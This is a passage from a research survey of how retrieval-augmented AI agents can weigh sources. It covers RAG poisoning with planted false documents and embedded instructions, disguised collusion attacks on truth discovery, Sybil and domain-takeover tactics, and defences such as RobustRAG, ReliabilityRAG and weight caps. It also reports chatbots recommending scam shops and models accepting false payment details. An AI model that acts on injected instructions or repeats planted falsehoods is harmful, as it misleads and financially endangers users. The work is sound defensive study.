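2. The system searches each source separately. The model answers from that source alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
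3. A filter discards answers that the retrieved text doesn't support, and another model groups answers that mean the same thing.
4. The sources take a weighted vote on each question. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winners, and its new weight is the number of sources times its reliability, minus 1. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

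To answer a user's question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable and stops when it has found a set number with relevant information, four in the main tests. It then takes a weighted vote among those sources' answers.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions with simulated sources. They used 200 questions per set to estimate reliability and another 1,400 to test the answers. RA-RAG beat majority voting and ordinary RAG, and came close to a version that knew every source's true reliability. In a harsher test with nine sources, each source was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Majority voting got much worse once more than four sources were right only 10% of the time, while RA-RAG continued to perform well.

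RA-RAG was almost as accurate when it consulted only four of 1,000 sources as when it consulted all of them (76.8% of questions correct, compared with 78.0%), and it processed 99.1% less text. The four sources had to be relevant as well as reliable. Accuracy was only 68.9% when RA-RAG picked the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance.

The researchers also checked claims against Google News to estimate the reliability of two politicians and of an X account that posts breaking news. The method estimated the account's reliability at 0.66, compared with 0.74 from manual fact-checking. It classified individual claims correctly 93% to 95% of the time for the politicians but only 80% of the time for the account, because few other sources had covered such recent events. A manipulator could exploit this weakness by lying about recent events.

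Each simulated source had a fixed chance of being right, so the results don't show how RA-RAG would cope with a source that is honest while the system estimates its reliability and lies afterwards. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable source may suddenly spread large amounts of false information, for instance after someone hacks an account. They consider this uncommon and leave continuous updating of the reliability estimates to future work.

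RA-RAG's weights would partly protect the agent in the example with five sources. They rise linearly with a source's reliability instead of increasing sharply as its record approaches perfection, so each colluder would get a weight of 4.00 and each honest source 2.89. If all five voted, the truth would win by 8.67 to 8.00. But to save a lot of computation, RA-RAG would consult only the four sources it rates most reliable. These would be both colluders and two of the three honest sources, so the honest sources would lose their majority and the lie would win by 8.00 to 5.78.

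### Starting from the type of source

If an agent starts by weighting all sources equally, the outcome depends on the majority, which is sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues cite an information-extraction task in which 62% of the correct answers came from only one or two of 18 systems. An agent could instead base its starting weights on what it knows about different kinds of source.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from July 2026, tests how much such knowledge helps by itself. It multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its source type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text. On ten health questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%.

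The method was much less effective against the ten false documents the researchers planted in the 120-document collection. These took 14 of the 50 top places, down from 16, even though they all carried low-rated labels. For two of the ten questions, more false documents reached the top five than before.

The paper acknowledges its limits. The researchers chose the numbers by hand, and ten questions are too few for a test of statistical significance. An attacker who faked a high-rated label could avoid the penalty entirely. An optional learning step adjusts the numbers after each question, but it takes its feedback from the answer key, which a real agent wouldn't have. A false document lowers the number for its type by 0.025 and a relevant one raises it by 0.015, so two relevant documents more than make up for a false one.

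*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines feedback with trust that spreads between related documents. Its experiments use synthetic contradictions, which are quite different from the lies of a source that waits for the right moment to deceive.

### Attackers who agree on purpose

Crowdsourcing researchers have studied what happens when attackers know how truth discovery works. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, target the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates two numbers for each worker: how often the worker says yes when the truth is yes, and how often the worker says no when the truth is no. An attacker who contradicts everybody gets low estimates and achieves little. Miao and colleagues instead look for the fake answers that maximise

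$$\text{results changed} + \lambda \times \text{estimated reliability of the fake workers},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about looking reliable. The fake workers agree with the honest ones on questions they couldn't win anyway. They then use the influence this earns them on questions that are easier to tip.

In one dataset, 64 real workers had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. Two disguised fake workers who labelled 250 photographs each changed more than 10% of the results. When disguised workers made up 27% of all workers, they changed nearly half of the results. Fake workers who answered at random or always contradicted the consensus changed very few. The model also gave the disguised workers high reliability scores compared with the real ones.

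The attack did far less damage to a collection of tweets, changing at most about 2% of the results. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, compared with about eight for each photograph, which probably explains part of the difference.

These attackers needed no period of good behaviour, because they submitted their honest and dishonest answers together. Forgetting factors and change detection can't help against this attack, because the attackers' behaviour doesn't change over time. The main version of the attack assumes that the attacker can see every honest answer. That is a strong assumption for crowdsourcing, but anyone can read honest websites.

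*Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* reports a similar disguised attack on a real system that collects sensor data from many participants. Tahmasebian's *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* also describes adversaries who answer some tasks reliably, so that the reliability model overestimates their reliability, and answer their target tasks wrongly.

Fang and colleagues attacked CRH itself, on tasks with numerical answers. In one test, 38 real workers had rated the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100. Adding four fake workers moved the targeted ratings by an average squared distance of 93.69, or roughly 10 points on the scale. The fake workers kept within the range of honest answers and gave up on texts where they had little chance of changing the result. In tests where 20% of the workers were fake, CRH gave the fake workers higher weights than the real ones.

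The researchers propose two defences. The first sorts the answers to each question by size, splits them into groups, takes the weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. Both reduced the damage substantially, but neither was safe when a large share of the workers were fake.

The grouping in the first defence needs care when there are few sources. If the three honest sources from the earlier example give a drug dose of 20 mg and the two colluders give 50 mg, a weighted average gives 38 mg. If the agent splits the sorted answers into three groups (20 and 20, 20 and 50, and 50 alone), the median of the group averages is 41 mg, even further from the honest sources' answer. A plain median of the five answers is 20 mg, but it ignores the sources' records.

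The second defence worked better in the tests, but it requires knowing how many attackers there are. It could also make a retrieval agent lose its best source. The most influential source may be an expert who is right when everyone else repeats a myth, and the main reason to use truth discovery is to let such an expert outweigh the majority.

### Making agreement count for more when the stakes are high

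Price oracles are services that supply outside data, such as exchange rates, to programs on a blockchain. Anyone can see how much money depends on each request, so a dishonest supplier can tell small tasks from large ones. *Safeguarding the Truth of High-Value Price Oracle Task* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts truth discovery to suppliers who are honest on small tasks and lie on large ones, the same tactic that Kerr and Cohen's simulated sellers used.

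Their method keeps a running total for each source. After each task, it adds the task's value times a number $d$, which is positive if the source's answer was close to the accepted one and negative if it was far away. The source's credibility is then

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varrho\, C / M}},$$

where $C$ is the running total, $M$ is the value of the current task and $\varrho$ is the share of tasks the source has taken part in. When the sources vote, half of a source's weight is its old credibility. The other half is the credibility it would have after its present answer, so an unusual answer counts for less straight away. In ordinary truth discovery, a source that suddenly lies keeps its full influence until the next task.

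Because the formula divides by $M$, credit from small tasks counts for little on large ones. If a source has taken part in every task and its running total is 50, its credibility on a task worth 1 is almost 1. On a task worth 1,000, the same credit raises its credibility only from 0.5 to 0.51, not counting its current answer.

Lies on large tasks have lasting effects. In the paper's worked example, $d$ is 0.265 for honest sources and −0.464 for the worse of two liars. At those rates, a source that told one lie on a task worth 1,000 would need about 1,750 honest answers on tasks worth 1 to offset it. Under the older method that Xian and colleagues used for comparison, bad behaviour stopped counting against a source after one or two honest rounds.

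Xian and colleagues simulated 20 data sources, eight of them malicious, and 20 nodes that relay the data, six of them malicious. The malicious participants were honest on small tasks and changed prices by up to 50% on large ones. Compared with the older method, the new one reduced the average error during attacks by 65.8% and the potential financial loss by 66.5%. The attackers followed a fixed script, and Xian and colleagues leave optimal attackers to future work.

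The worked example is less impressive than the simulation. Three sources report a price of 1.0, and two that had higher credibility suddenly report 0.5 and 0.4. Ordinary truth discovery gives 0.757. The new method reduces the error by only about 7%, giving 0.774, while a plain median would have given 1.0.

The method also depends on an honest majority, because $d$ measures distance from the accepted answer, not from the truth. If colluding sources got a false answer accepted on a task worth 1,000, they would gain a lot of lasting credit and the honest sources would lose a lot. Weighting by stakes therefore makes the agent's most serious mistakes the hardest to undo.

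### When can agreement replace feedback?

Agreement can replace feedback when many sources observe the same thing independently, as several weather stations do, and when there are many ways to be wrong. It works poorly on obscure questions that only one or two websites answer and on breaking news that only one source has covered. It also fails when many websites repeat a claim from the same source, unless the agent can detect the copying.

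Weighting sources by past agreement protects better than a majority vote against an attacker who creates many new websites. Under the log-odds rule, a source with no record has a weight of zero, so even a thousand new websites would have no influence. In a majority vote, four would be enough to outvote three honest sources. But the method is worse than a majority vote against a patient attacker, because two websites with perfect records can outweigh the same three honest sources.

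A little real feedback can make up for much of this weakness. Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known truths improves truth discovery. In the example with five sources, suppose the agent checks the tenth question elsewhere and learns that the colluders lied. If they lie again, the honest sources will outvote them by 3.30 to 3.22. Without the check, the colluders would win by 4.80 to 2.08. The choice of question matters, because checking any of the first nine would only have confirmed the colluders' perfect record.

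## How far should one trusted source be able to move one answer?

One source should be able to settle a minor question but not a high-stakes one, however good its record. The limits on total damage described earlier don't ensure this, because a source that has given enough help can still tell one lie that is fully believed. Language models don't ensure it either. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found that a single false passage misled a small model 35.7% of the time, and three misled it 72.0%. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured the influence of four sources on a model's output. On marketing and public health questions, a source that described a valid-looking method with valid statistics had 77% to 92% of the influence, compared with 25% under an equal split. A dependable limit therefore has to be enforced outside the model.

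### Reading each document separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question several times, each time from a different document or small group of documents. One version then counts how many answers contain each keyword, so a false document can add at most one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. The system discards the rare keywords, and the model writes the final answer from the rest without seeing the documents again.

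This makes it possible to calculate the worst case. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about news, one version of RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody was attacking, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a small, fixed number of passages. Ordinary RAG had no such guarantee.

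RobustRAG ignores search rank and publication dates because attackers can manipulate them. This helps against a build-then-exploit attack, since a website with 200 correct claims gets no more influence than any other. But a worthless new website also gets as much influence as a reliable, long-standing one, and the method can work only if useful documents outnumber malicious ones.

Reading documents separately also makes it harder to combine facts from several of them. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG with Mistral-7B and no attack. Its accuracy was 64% on Natural Questions, compared with 71% for ordinary RAG, and 57% compared with 73% on HotpotQA, where questions typically need facts from more than one document. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes a lighter form of separation. The model receives all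 the documents together, but while it processes one document it can't draw on the text of another.

### Finding the largest group that agrees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, let a document's rank or reliability score affect the result. With up to about 20 documents, their system works as follows:

1. The language model answers the question from each document alone. The system drops documents from which the model answers "I don't know".
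2. A smaller model, trained to detect contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The language model reads the documents in that set together and writes the final answer.

In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user asks for the best-selling smartphone in the US. Three documents lead to the answer "iPhone" or "iPhone 14" and two lead to "fakePhone". The system keeps the first three, so the final answer doesn't depend on the other two.

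If an attacker controls $k'$ of the $k$ documents and the contradiction detector makes no mistakes, the system keeps exactly the honest documents whenever $k' < k/2$. The honest documents agree with one another, so they form a consistent set of size $k-k'$. Each false document contradicts all of the honest ones, so a consistent set that includes a false document can have at most $k'$ members.

With an imperfect detector, the proof covers only attacks on up to a fifth of the documents. If the detector's errors are independent and rare enough, the probability that a false document gets through falls exponentially as $k$ grows. With 20 documents, four of them false, one choice of the theorem's parameters requires the detector to wrongly flag fewer than about 1.6% of honest pairs and miss fewer than about 25% of real contradictions. The theorem doesn't give an exact probability for so few documents,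 so Shen and colleagues also ran simulations. False documents rarely got through unless there were more than about three among 10 documents or seven among 20, even though the simulated detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions.

Checking every possible set becomes too slow when there are many documents. For 50 documents, the system draws 20 samples of two documents each, and documents with more weight are more likely to enter a sample. The model answers from each sample, and the system looks for the largest consistent set of samples. The weights could come from reliability scores, but in the experiments they came from rank, with each document weighing 10% less than the one above it.

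### When the liar is at the top

Shen and colleagues rely on rank because search engines have spent more than two decades making the top positions hard to manipulate. But a patient manipulator can reach a high position by being useful. If a retrieval agent ranked documents by trust score, an attacker who had successfully built up trust in order to exploit it would be at or near the top.

The next table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when given 50 documents, after the researchers replaced one with a false text. No source in the tested retrieval systems had built up a track record, so the top position stands in for a trusted source.

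| Questions | System | No attack | False document ranked 1st | Ranked 25th | Ranked 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | No defence | 71% | 45% | 61% | 61% |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG | 66% | 63% | 65% | 61% |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 77% | 64% | 75% | 76% |
| Natural Questions | No defence | 65.4% | 59.0% | 62.8% | 63.6% |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG | 63.4% | 60.4% | 62.4% | 62.2% |
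| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 68.6% | 63.6% | 67.6% | 68.0% |

On RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG lost 13 percentage points when the false document was at the top and one point when it was at the bottom. It still matched or beat RobustRAG in every column here. On a third set of questions, TriviaQA, it did worse than RobustRAG when the false document was at the top (59.6% against 62.6%) and much better when it was at the bottom (74.6% against 63.0%).

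In another test, using Mistral-7B, the false document contained an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. On RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG gave the attacker's answer to about 22% of questions when that document ranked first and about 1% when it ranked last. The document reached the final set for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked 50th.

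Most of this difference comes from the weights. By calculation, at least one of the 20 samples includes the top document for 99% of questions, the 25th for about 28% and the 50th for about 2%. ReliabilityRAG resists malicious low-ranked documents largely because it seldom samples any document ranked that low, so it misses legitimate ones just as often.

The proof for the consistent set doesn't depend on where the false document ranks, so it should also protect the agent from a false document from a trusted source. However, it counts only documents relevant to the question. On average, 26% of the documents that Shen and colleagues retrieved for RealtimeQA contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. If three honest documents and one false one answer a question, the false one makes up more than a fifth of the total, and the proof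 for an imperfect detector no longer applies. If only one honest document and one false one answer it, the sets are equally large and the system accepts whichever ranks higher, so a false document from a trusted source wins.

The guarantee for sampling weakens directly as the liar gains weight. If false documents hold a share $\eta$ of the total weight, a sample of two is free of them with probability $(1-\eta)^2$. Shen and colleagues' bound then gives the minimum probability that at least half of 20 samples are clean:

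$$1 - e^{-40\left((1-\eta)^2 - 1/2\right)^2}, \quad \text{provided that } (1-\eta)^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

| Liar's share of the weight | Clean samples, on average | Guaranteed probability that at least half are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 81% | 97.9% |
| 20% | 64% | 54% |
| 30% | 49% | No guarantee |

An agent that gave its favourite source 30% of the weight would lose the guarantee completely. Even 10%, the top document's share in the experiments, is less safe than it appears in the table, because a clean sample may contain no answer and so can't help outvote a lying source.

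### Filters that ignore reputation

Several defences from 2026 filter out false documents without considering the source's record, so a source that lies gains nothing from having earned trust. Quan and colleagues' RAGSentinel feeds the question and each document to a separate language model and records how the document changes that model's internal state. It then discards the documents whose effect differs most from the majority's. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B where one document in ten was false, the attacker's answer appeared for 3% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 6% under RobustRAG and 38% with no defence. But when there was no attack, RAGSentinel lowered accuracy from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 86% to 72% on another dataset, MS-MARCO.

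RAGSentinel's proof assumes that fewer than half the documents are false and that the false ones look different from the honest ones in the separate model's internal state. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will look different. A well-written page that changes one number in a drug dose might not stand out.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible group of three from eight retrieved documents, represents each group as a vector, and finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. This guarantees a limit on how far one false document can move the combined vector, because 35 of the 56 groups exclude that document. The guarantee doesn't cover two false documents, since only 20 groups exclude both. Even with one, the limit doesn't ensure that the answer stays correct. In tests with Mistral-7B, the attacker's answer appeared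 for 1% of Natural Questions, compared with 9% under RobustRAG, but accuracy on HotpotQA under attack was only 37%, compared with RobustRAG's 56%.

*GuardRAG* (2026) looks for suspicious groups of similar documents. It has two stated weaknesses. A small number of false documents may not form a recognisable group, and honest documents that agree closely may look coordinated. This kind of filter suits attacks that use many similar documents, but a patient manipulator with one trusted website needs only one false document.

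### A cap and independent agreement

A simple rule can combine the advantages of keeping records with those of ignoring them. The agent uses a source's record to decide whether to consult it, but limits how much any record can count in a single answer:

1. Before reading any documents, the agent sets the stakes and decides which sources are eligible.
2. It answers from each source separately and counts sources that share an owner or an origin as one.
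3. It weights each answer by the source's record, up to a fixed cap.
4. It relies on the combined answer only if the probability of error is low enough for the stakes. Otherwise it says that it can't confirm the answer.

Under the log-odds formula from truth discovery, a source with 200 correct claims and no errors has a weight of 5.30 and can move a yes-or-no answer from 50% to 99.5%. If the agent caps every weight at $\ln 9$, or 2.20, one source can move the answer from 50% to at most 90%, and each further agreeing source at the cap multiplies the odds by nine. If the agent accepts an expected harm (the stakes multiplied by the probability of error) of at most 1, it can rely on $n$ agreeing sources at the cap for stakes of up to $9^n + 1$.

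| Independent sources that agree | Probability that they are right | Highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 82 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 730 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 6,562 |

A question with stakes of 1,000 therefore needs four sources. If the source with 200 truths lies on that question and nobody else answers it, the agent doesn't rely on the lie. If two honest sources, each right seven times in nine, contradict the lie, the agent gives the lie a probability of 97% without the cap and 56% with it. At 56%, the agent still leans slightly towards the lie but is far too unsure to act on it. The cap alone wouldn't have stopped it from choosing the lie, so the agent needs both parts of the rule.

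The probabilities in the table assume that sources make mistakes independently. Four colluding sources could still get the agent to accept a lie with stakes of 1,000, and under this formula each would reach the cap after only eight correct claims. The agent should therefore require a much longer record before a source can count towards a high-stakes answer. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memories, also caps each party's weight. The type of source can change how much agreement a memory needs but can never replace that agreement.

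The agent also has to apply the cap in the right place. In *Utility Under Attack*, the memory system added a trust bonus to each item's relevance score. The original bonus was too small to have a measurable effect. A larger bonus protected the memory when untrusted items were mostly harmless. But when the correct evidence came from untrusted sources, none of it reached the model, and accuracy fell to about 4%. The paper recommends limiting how much of the retrieved material can come from untrusted channels, but doesn't test this. Even with that limit, a persuasive page could still dominate the model's answer, so combining separate answers is safer.

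Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, give the strongest guarantee for independent agreement. They assume that an attacker controls up to $k$ independent parties and that all others report the truth. To avoid accepting a lie, the agent needs at least $k+1$ parties and must refuse to act unless they all agree, which lets a single liar block every answer. To get the right answer despite the liars, the agent needs at least $2k+1$ parties and should accept the answer that all but at most $k$ of them give. Protecting against one liar therefore takes two parties if the agent may refuse and three if it must answer.

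Pandey and colleagues tested both rules on agents making payments. In one test the agents used five documents, one of which could contain a false detail and text designed to persuade the model to accept it. Four of the five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted the false detail every time they read that document alone. When these four read all the documents together, they proposed the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of the 54 attacks. Only Claude Opus 4.8 resisted. The rule that lets one party differ prevented every wrong payment and blocked at most 3.8% of payments when there was no attack. In a test with three documents, requiring them all to agree also prevented every wrong payment, but it blocked up to 12% of payments when there was no attack. The attacks didn't adapt to the models' responses, and no source had earned trust beforehand. But both rules give each party one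 vote regardless of its past, so an attacker with a long honest record would still have had only one vote.

### When only one source knows

Requiring sources to agree would prevent an agent from using much of what it finds. Pandey and colleagues examined records of 70,966 people, companies and other entities under sanctions. Only 25.4% appeared to have support from two or more independent authorities, and 14.9% from three or more. These figures are upper limits, because authorities that look independent may use the same information. An agent that needed confirmation from two independent authorities would be unable to confirm at least 74.6% of the records.

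No better way of combining documents can solve this. If one source says that a company's bank account ends in 12, the agent sees the same evidence whether the source is honest or lying. Pandey and colleagues prove that an agent that must never accept a lie has to refuse in this situation, unless it has something it can trust regardless of the documents. In their payment system, the account has to match the payee's name at the bank and appear on a list the company approved earlier.

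A company's documents can sometimes settle a question on their own. If a user asks what returns policy a shop advertises, the shop's website is the right place to look, and a second website would probably have copied it from there. If the user asks whether a supplement the shop sells is safe, the shop's word isn't enough to settle it. The agent can still report that the shop calls the supplement safe, as long as it doesn't present the claim as confirmed.

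With breaking news, the agent can often wait for a second report, but waiting has a downside too. Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 50. Relying on a single source is then worthwhile only if more than 98% of its claims on such questions are true. Even 200 correct claims can't show that a source meets this standard if most of them answered trivial questions.

The agent can reduce the harm caused by waiting for confirmation if it acts sooner on warnings than on reassurances. If one website reports that a medicine is contaminated, the agent can pass on the warning as unconfirmed and suggest asking a pharmacist before the next dose, but it should wait for independent confirmation if the website reports that doubling the dose is safe. A manipulator could still use false warnings to damage a competitor's product, so the agent also needs to limit how often one source can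 trigger a warning.

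## Who or what should a reputation belong to?

A trust score should belong to whoever controls what a source publishes, because that person or company decides whether to lie. An agent seldom knows who that is, so it has to attach its records to a page, an account name or a web address instead. The caps and penalties described so far apply to each source separately, so a manipulator who can change what counts as a source can avoid them.

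### Too coarse or too fine

One score for a whole platform is too coarse because it gives a newly planted comment, like those in the Reddit experiment, credit that other people earned. If the agent scores each account separately, a new account gets no such credit, but a liar can abandon an account once its score drops and open another.

| What the agent scores | What a manipulator can do | What the agent loses |
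|---|---|---|
| A page | Put each lie on a new page, or edit a page that has earned trust | Nearly every page is a stranger |
| An account | Drop the account after a lie, or buy an old one | Accounts that post rarely never earn a score |
| A named author | Put a respected name on a false article | Good writers who publish without a name |
| A domain (a website's address) | Post on an open platform, rent space on a good site, or buy a lapsed address | Good authors on poor sites |
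| An owner | Hide behind several companies | Good sites whose owner also runs a bad one |

The best unit to assign a reputation to depends on who can publish. A newspaper's domain is a reasonable choice if editors approve every article, but on an open platform, the account is better.

The agent can also let a new account start from what is typical of its platform. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* uses a standard formula for this when it rates researchers:

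$$\text{score} = \frac{n f + n_0 m}{n + n_0}$$

For an account, $n$ is the number of its claims the agent has checked, $f$ is the share that were true, $m$ is the starting value, and $n_0$ (5 in the paper) is how many checked claims the starting value counts for. The paper starts its measures of merit at the lower quartile, because starting at the platform's average would give every new account the platform's good reputation. If the lower quartile is 0.70, a new account starts at 0.70 and reaches 0.94 after 20 checked claims that are all true.

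### Why liars change their names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retell a newspaper story about a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and she joined another.

The Beta score makes this kind of move worthwhile. With a threshold of 0.9, a source at the threshold needs nine truths to make up for each lie, while a new name needs only eight to reach the threshold. If each lie counts ten times, the old name needs 90 truths to make up for one lie, and the new one still needs eight. The more harshly an agent penalizes lies, the more a liar gains by starting again under a new name, as sellers did when they re-entered Kerr and Cohen's simulated markets.

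Some honest sources would also gain by starting again under a new identity. In the simulations in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, a newcomer ranks above about 27% of accounts, and 23% of honest accounts would rank higher if they started again. If newcomers started in the middle, the share would be about half. Any account that ranks below a newcomer has a reason to start again, unless a new identity costs more than the higher rank is worth.

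### What newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick asked how well a community can do when its members can change names whenever they like. In their game, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before. After each round a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leave, and newcomers replace them.

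When nobody can change names, players can simply punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. When names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players then have to treat newcomers worse than established players. In the equilibrium that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate and established players sometimes cheat them, just often enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again. The average payoff per round is then about

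$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

If a tenth of the players leave after each round, this is 0.947, about 5% less than full cooperation would give.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must expect to do better than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating and restarting. The community could spare newcomers this disadvantage after any round in which nobody cheated, but in a large population somebody nearly always cheats by accident.

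This result conflicts with a requirement in *Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) that newcomers neither gain an advantage from being new nor suffer a penalty for it. When new names are free, a community can't fully meet that requirement without giving up some cooperation. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang) reaches a similar conclusion from an evolutionary model, in which cooperative players can defeat those who keep changing names only if they seldom cooperate with strangers.

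For a retrieval agent, a newcomer's dues are true claims that the agent doesn't rely on. Suppose the agent counts each lie ten times and treats every new source as though it had already told one. A new source then needs 98 truths to reach a trust score of 0.9, while an existing source needs 90 to make up for one lie, so it has no reason to start again under a new name. But making up for two lies takes 180 truths, so starting again would be quicker. An honest new website also has to wait until 98 of its claims are confirmed, and a small one may never get that many.

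Newcomers' dues needn't be a complete waste. In Friedman and Resnick's model, letting established players gain what newcomers lose is more efficient than having newcomers start slowly with small stakes. An agent can similarly get some value from a source it doesn't yet trust by treating the source's claims as leads to check elsewhere.

### Fees, vouching and one name per person

An entry fee would let a community trust newcomers immediately, but some people can pay more easily than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. Cheating once gains a player 1 point, so the fee has to be at least about 100 to deter the rich. A poor player who expects to stay for ten rounds can gain only about 10 points and won't join at that price. On the web, a fee that deterred a supplement company would probably shut out a volunteer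 who writes about a rare disease.

MagMell, the publishing network proposed in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, relies mainly on vouching instead. A member who vouches for a newcomer stakes some reputation for a year and loses it if the newcomer turns out to be a fake or a colluder. Each member can vouch for only about five newcomers a year. A newcomer can also join by earning recognition from at least two separate communities, since isolated researchers may not know any members.

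Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for them in each community, without learning what the pseudonym is. They compare the method to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The person seals a chosen pseudonym inside, the intermediary signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. Cryptographic signatures can work the same way. People can still use uncertified names, but others have good reason to distrust anyone who does.

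In the model this restores almost full cooperation, even when some players are much richer than others. It would be harder to apply to websites. A company could pay its employees or strangers to apply for identifiers. Most existing sites also have no such certificate, so an agent that insisted on one would have little to read. And if each medical forum issued its own identifiers, a liar could move from one forum to the next, which a shared system would prevent.

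### Many names at once

A manipulator can also use many names together, which is called a Sybil attack. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation rule can resist this attack. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings or links, not on the participants' names.

The reason is that an attacker can copy the whole network, using fake sites that praise one another exactly as the real ones do. The copy of the most trusted site then has the same position as the original, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score.

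Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric rules, which measure reputation from a particular participant's point of view, can resist the attack. One such rule, based on maximum flow, treats each trust relationship as a pipe with a limited capacity. A site's score is the most that can flow to it from the agent. Suppose an agent trusts a medical site with a capacity of 10, and that site trusts the attacker's site with a capacity of 3. However many fake sites the attacker creates, and however strongly they endorse one another, none can score more than 3, because everything that reaches them has to pass through the pipe of capacity 3.

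But each fake site can score 3. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that maximum flow meets Cheng and Friedman's standards but still lets an attacker profit from the fake sites' combined score. One endorsement worth 3 would give a hundred fake sites a combined score of 300. If an agent required four trusted sources to agree before it answered an important question, this attacker could supply all four. The agent can prevent this by calculating the flow to all the agreeing sites together, because they then have to share the 3.

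An agent that scores sites only by its own checks already judges them from a personal point of view. The impossibility result matters more for a service that pools ratings from many agents. Such a service needs some participants it trusts from the start. Even with those participants, these rules limit what an attacker gains from extra names but not what it gains from an endorsement it earned honestly.

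### Buying or renting a good name

A manipulator may spend less money taking over someone else's record than building one. If a health charity lets its domain lapse, a supplement seller can register it, and an agent that scores domains will credit the seller with the charity's 200 true statements. A seller can also pay a respected newspaper to host its articles. Google's spam policies have covered both practices since 2024. They define "expired domain abuse" as buying a lapsed domain mainly to exploit its search standing with content of little value, and "site reputation abuse" as publishing third-party content on an established site to exploit that site's standing. An agent that searches with Google benefits when Google catches such abuse, but it also has to protect any scores it stores itself.

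An old or borrowed name can easily mislead chatbots that give shopping advice. In *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy a brand's products and whether it had regional websites. The chatbots sometimes showed sites that imitated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without comment and only 9% warned the shopper away. Smaller brands were the most likely to be replaced by such sites.

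A score for each domain would help against imitations, because a lookalike address has no record of its own, but the agent has to match the exact address and not just the brand's name. Such a score would make the agent more vulnerable to a scammer who revived a dead retailer at its old address, since the scammer would inherit the retailer's score. The published rates combine imitations, revivals and knockoffs, so they don't show how common each is.

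An agent that scores domains therefore needs to notice when a site changes hands. There are several signs it could look for, although how well they would work for retrieval agents appears to be untested:

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The domain lapsed and somebody registered it again | The old owner forgot to renew it |
| The legal notice or registration record names a new company | The owner reorganised the business |
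| The site disappeared for months and then returned | The owner was rebuilding it |
| Hosting, contact details and payment details all changed at once | The owner switched suppliers |
| The subjects, language or authors changed abruptly | The site hired a new editor |

Each sign is weak evidence alone, but a lapsed registration followed by a new company and a new subject is strong evidence. The agent can turn its suspicion into a score by averaging the old record with a newcomer's. If it sees a 30% chance that the source with 200 truths has a new owner, the score falls from 0.995 to

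$$0.7 \times 0.995 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85.$$

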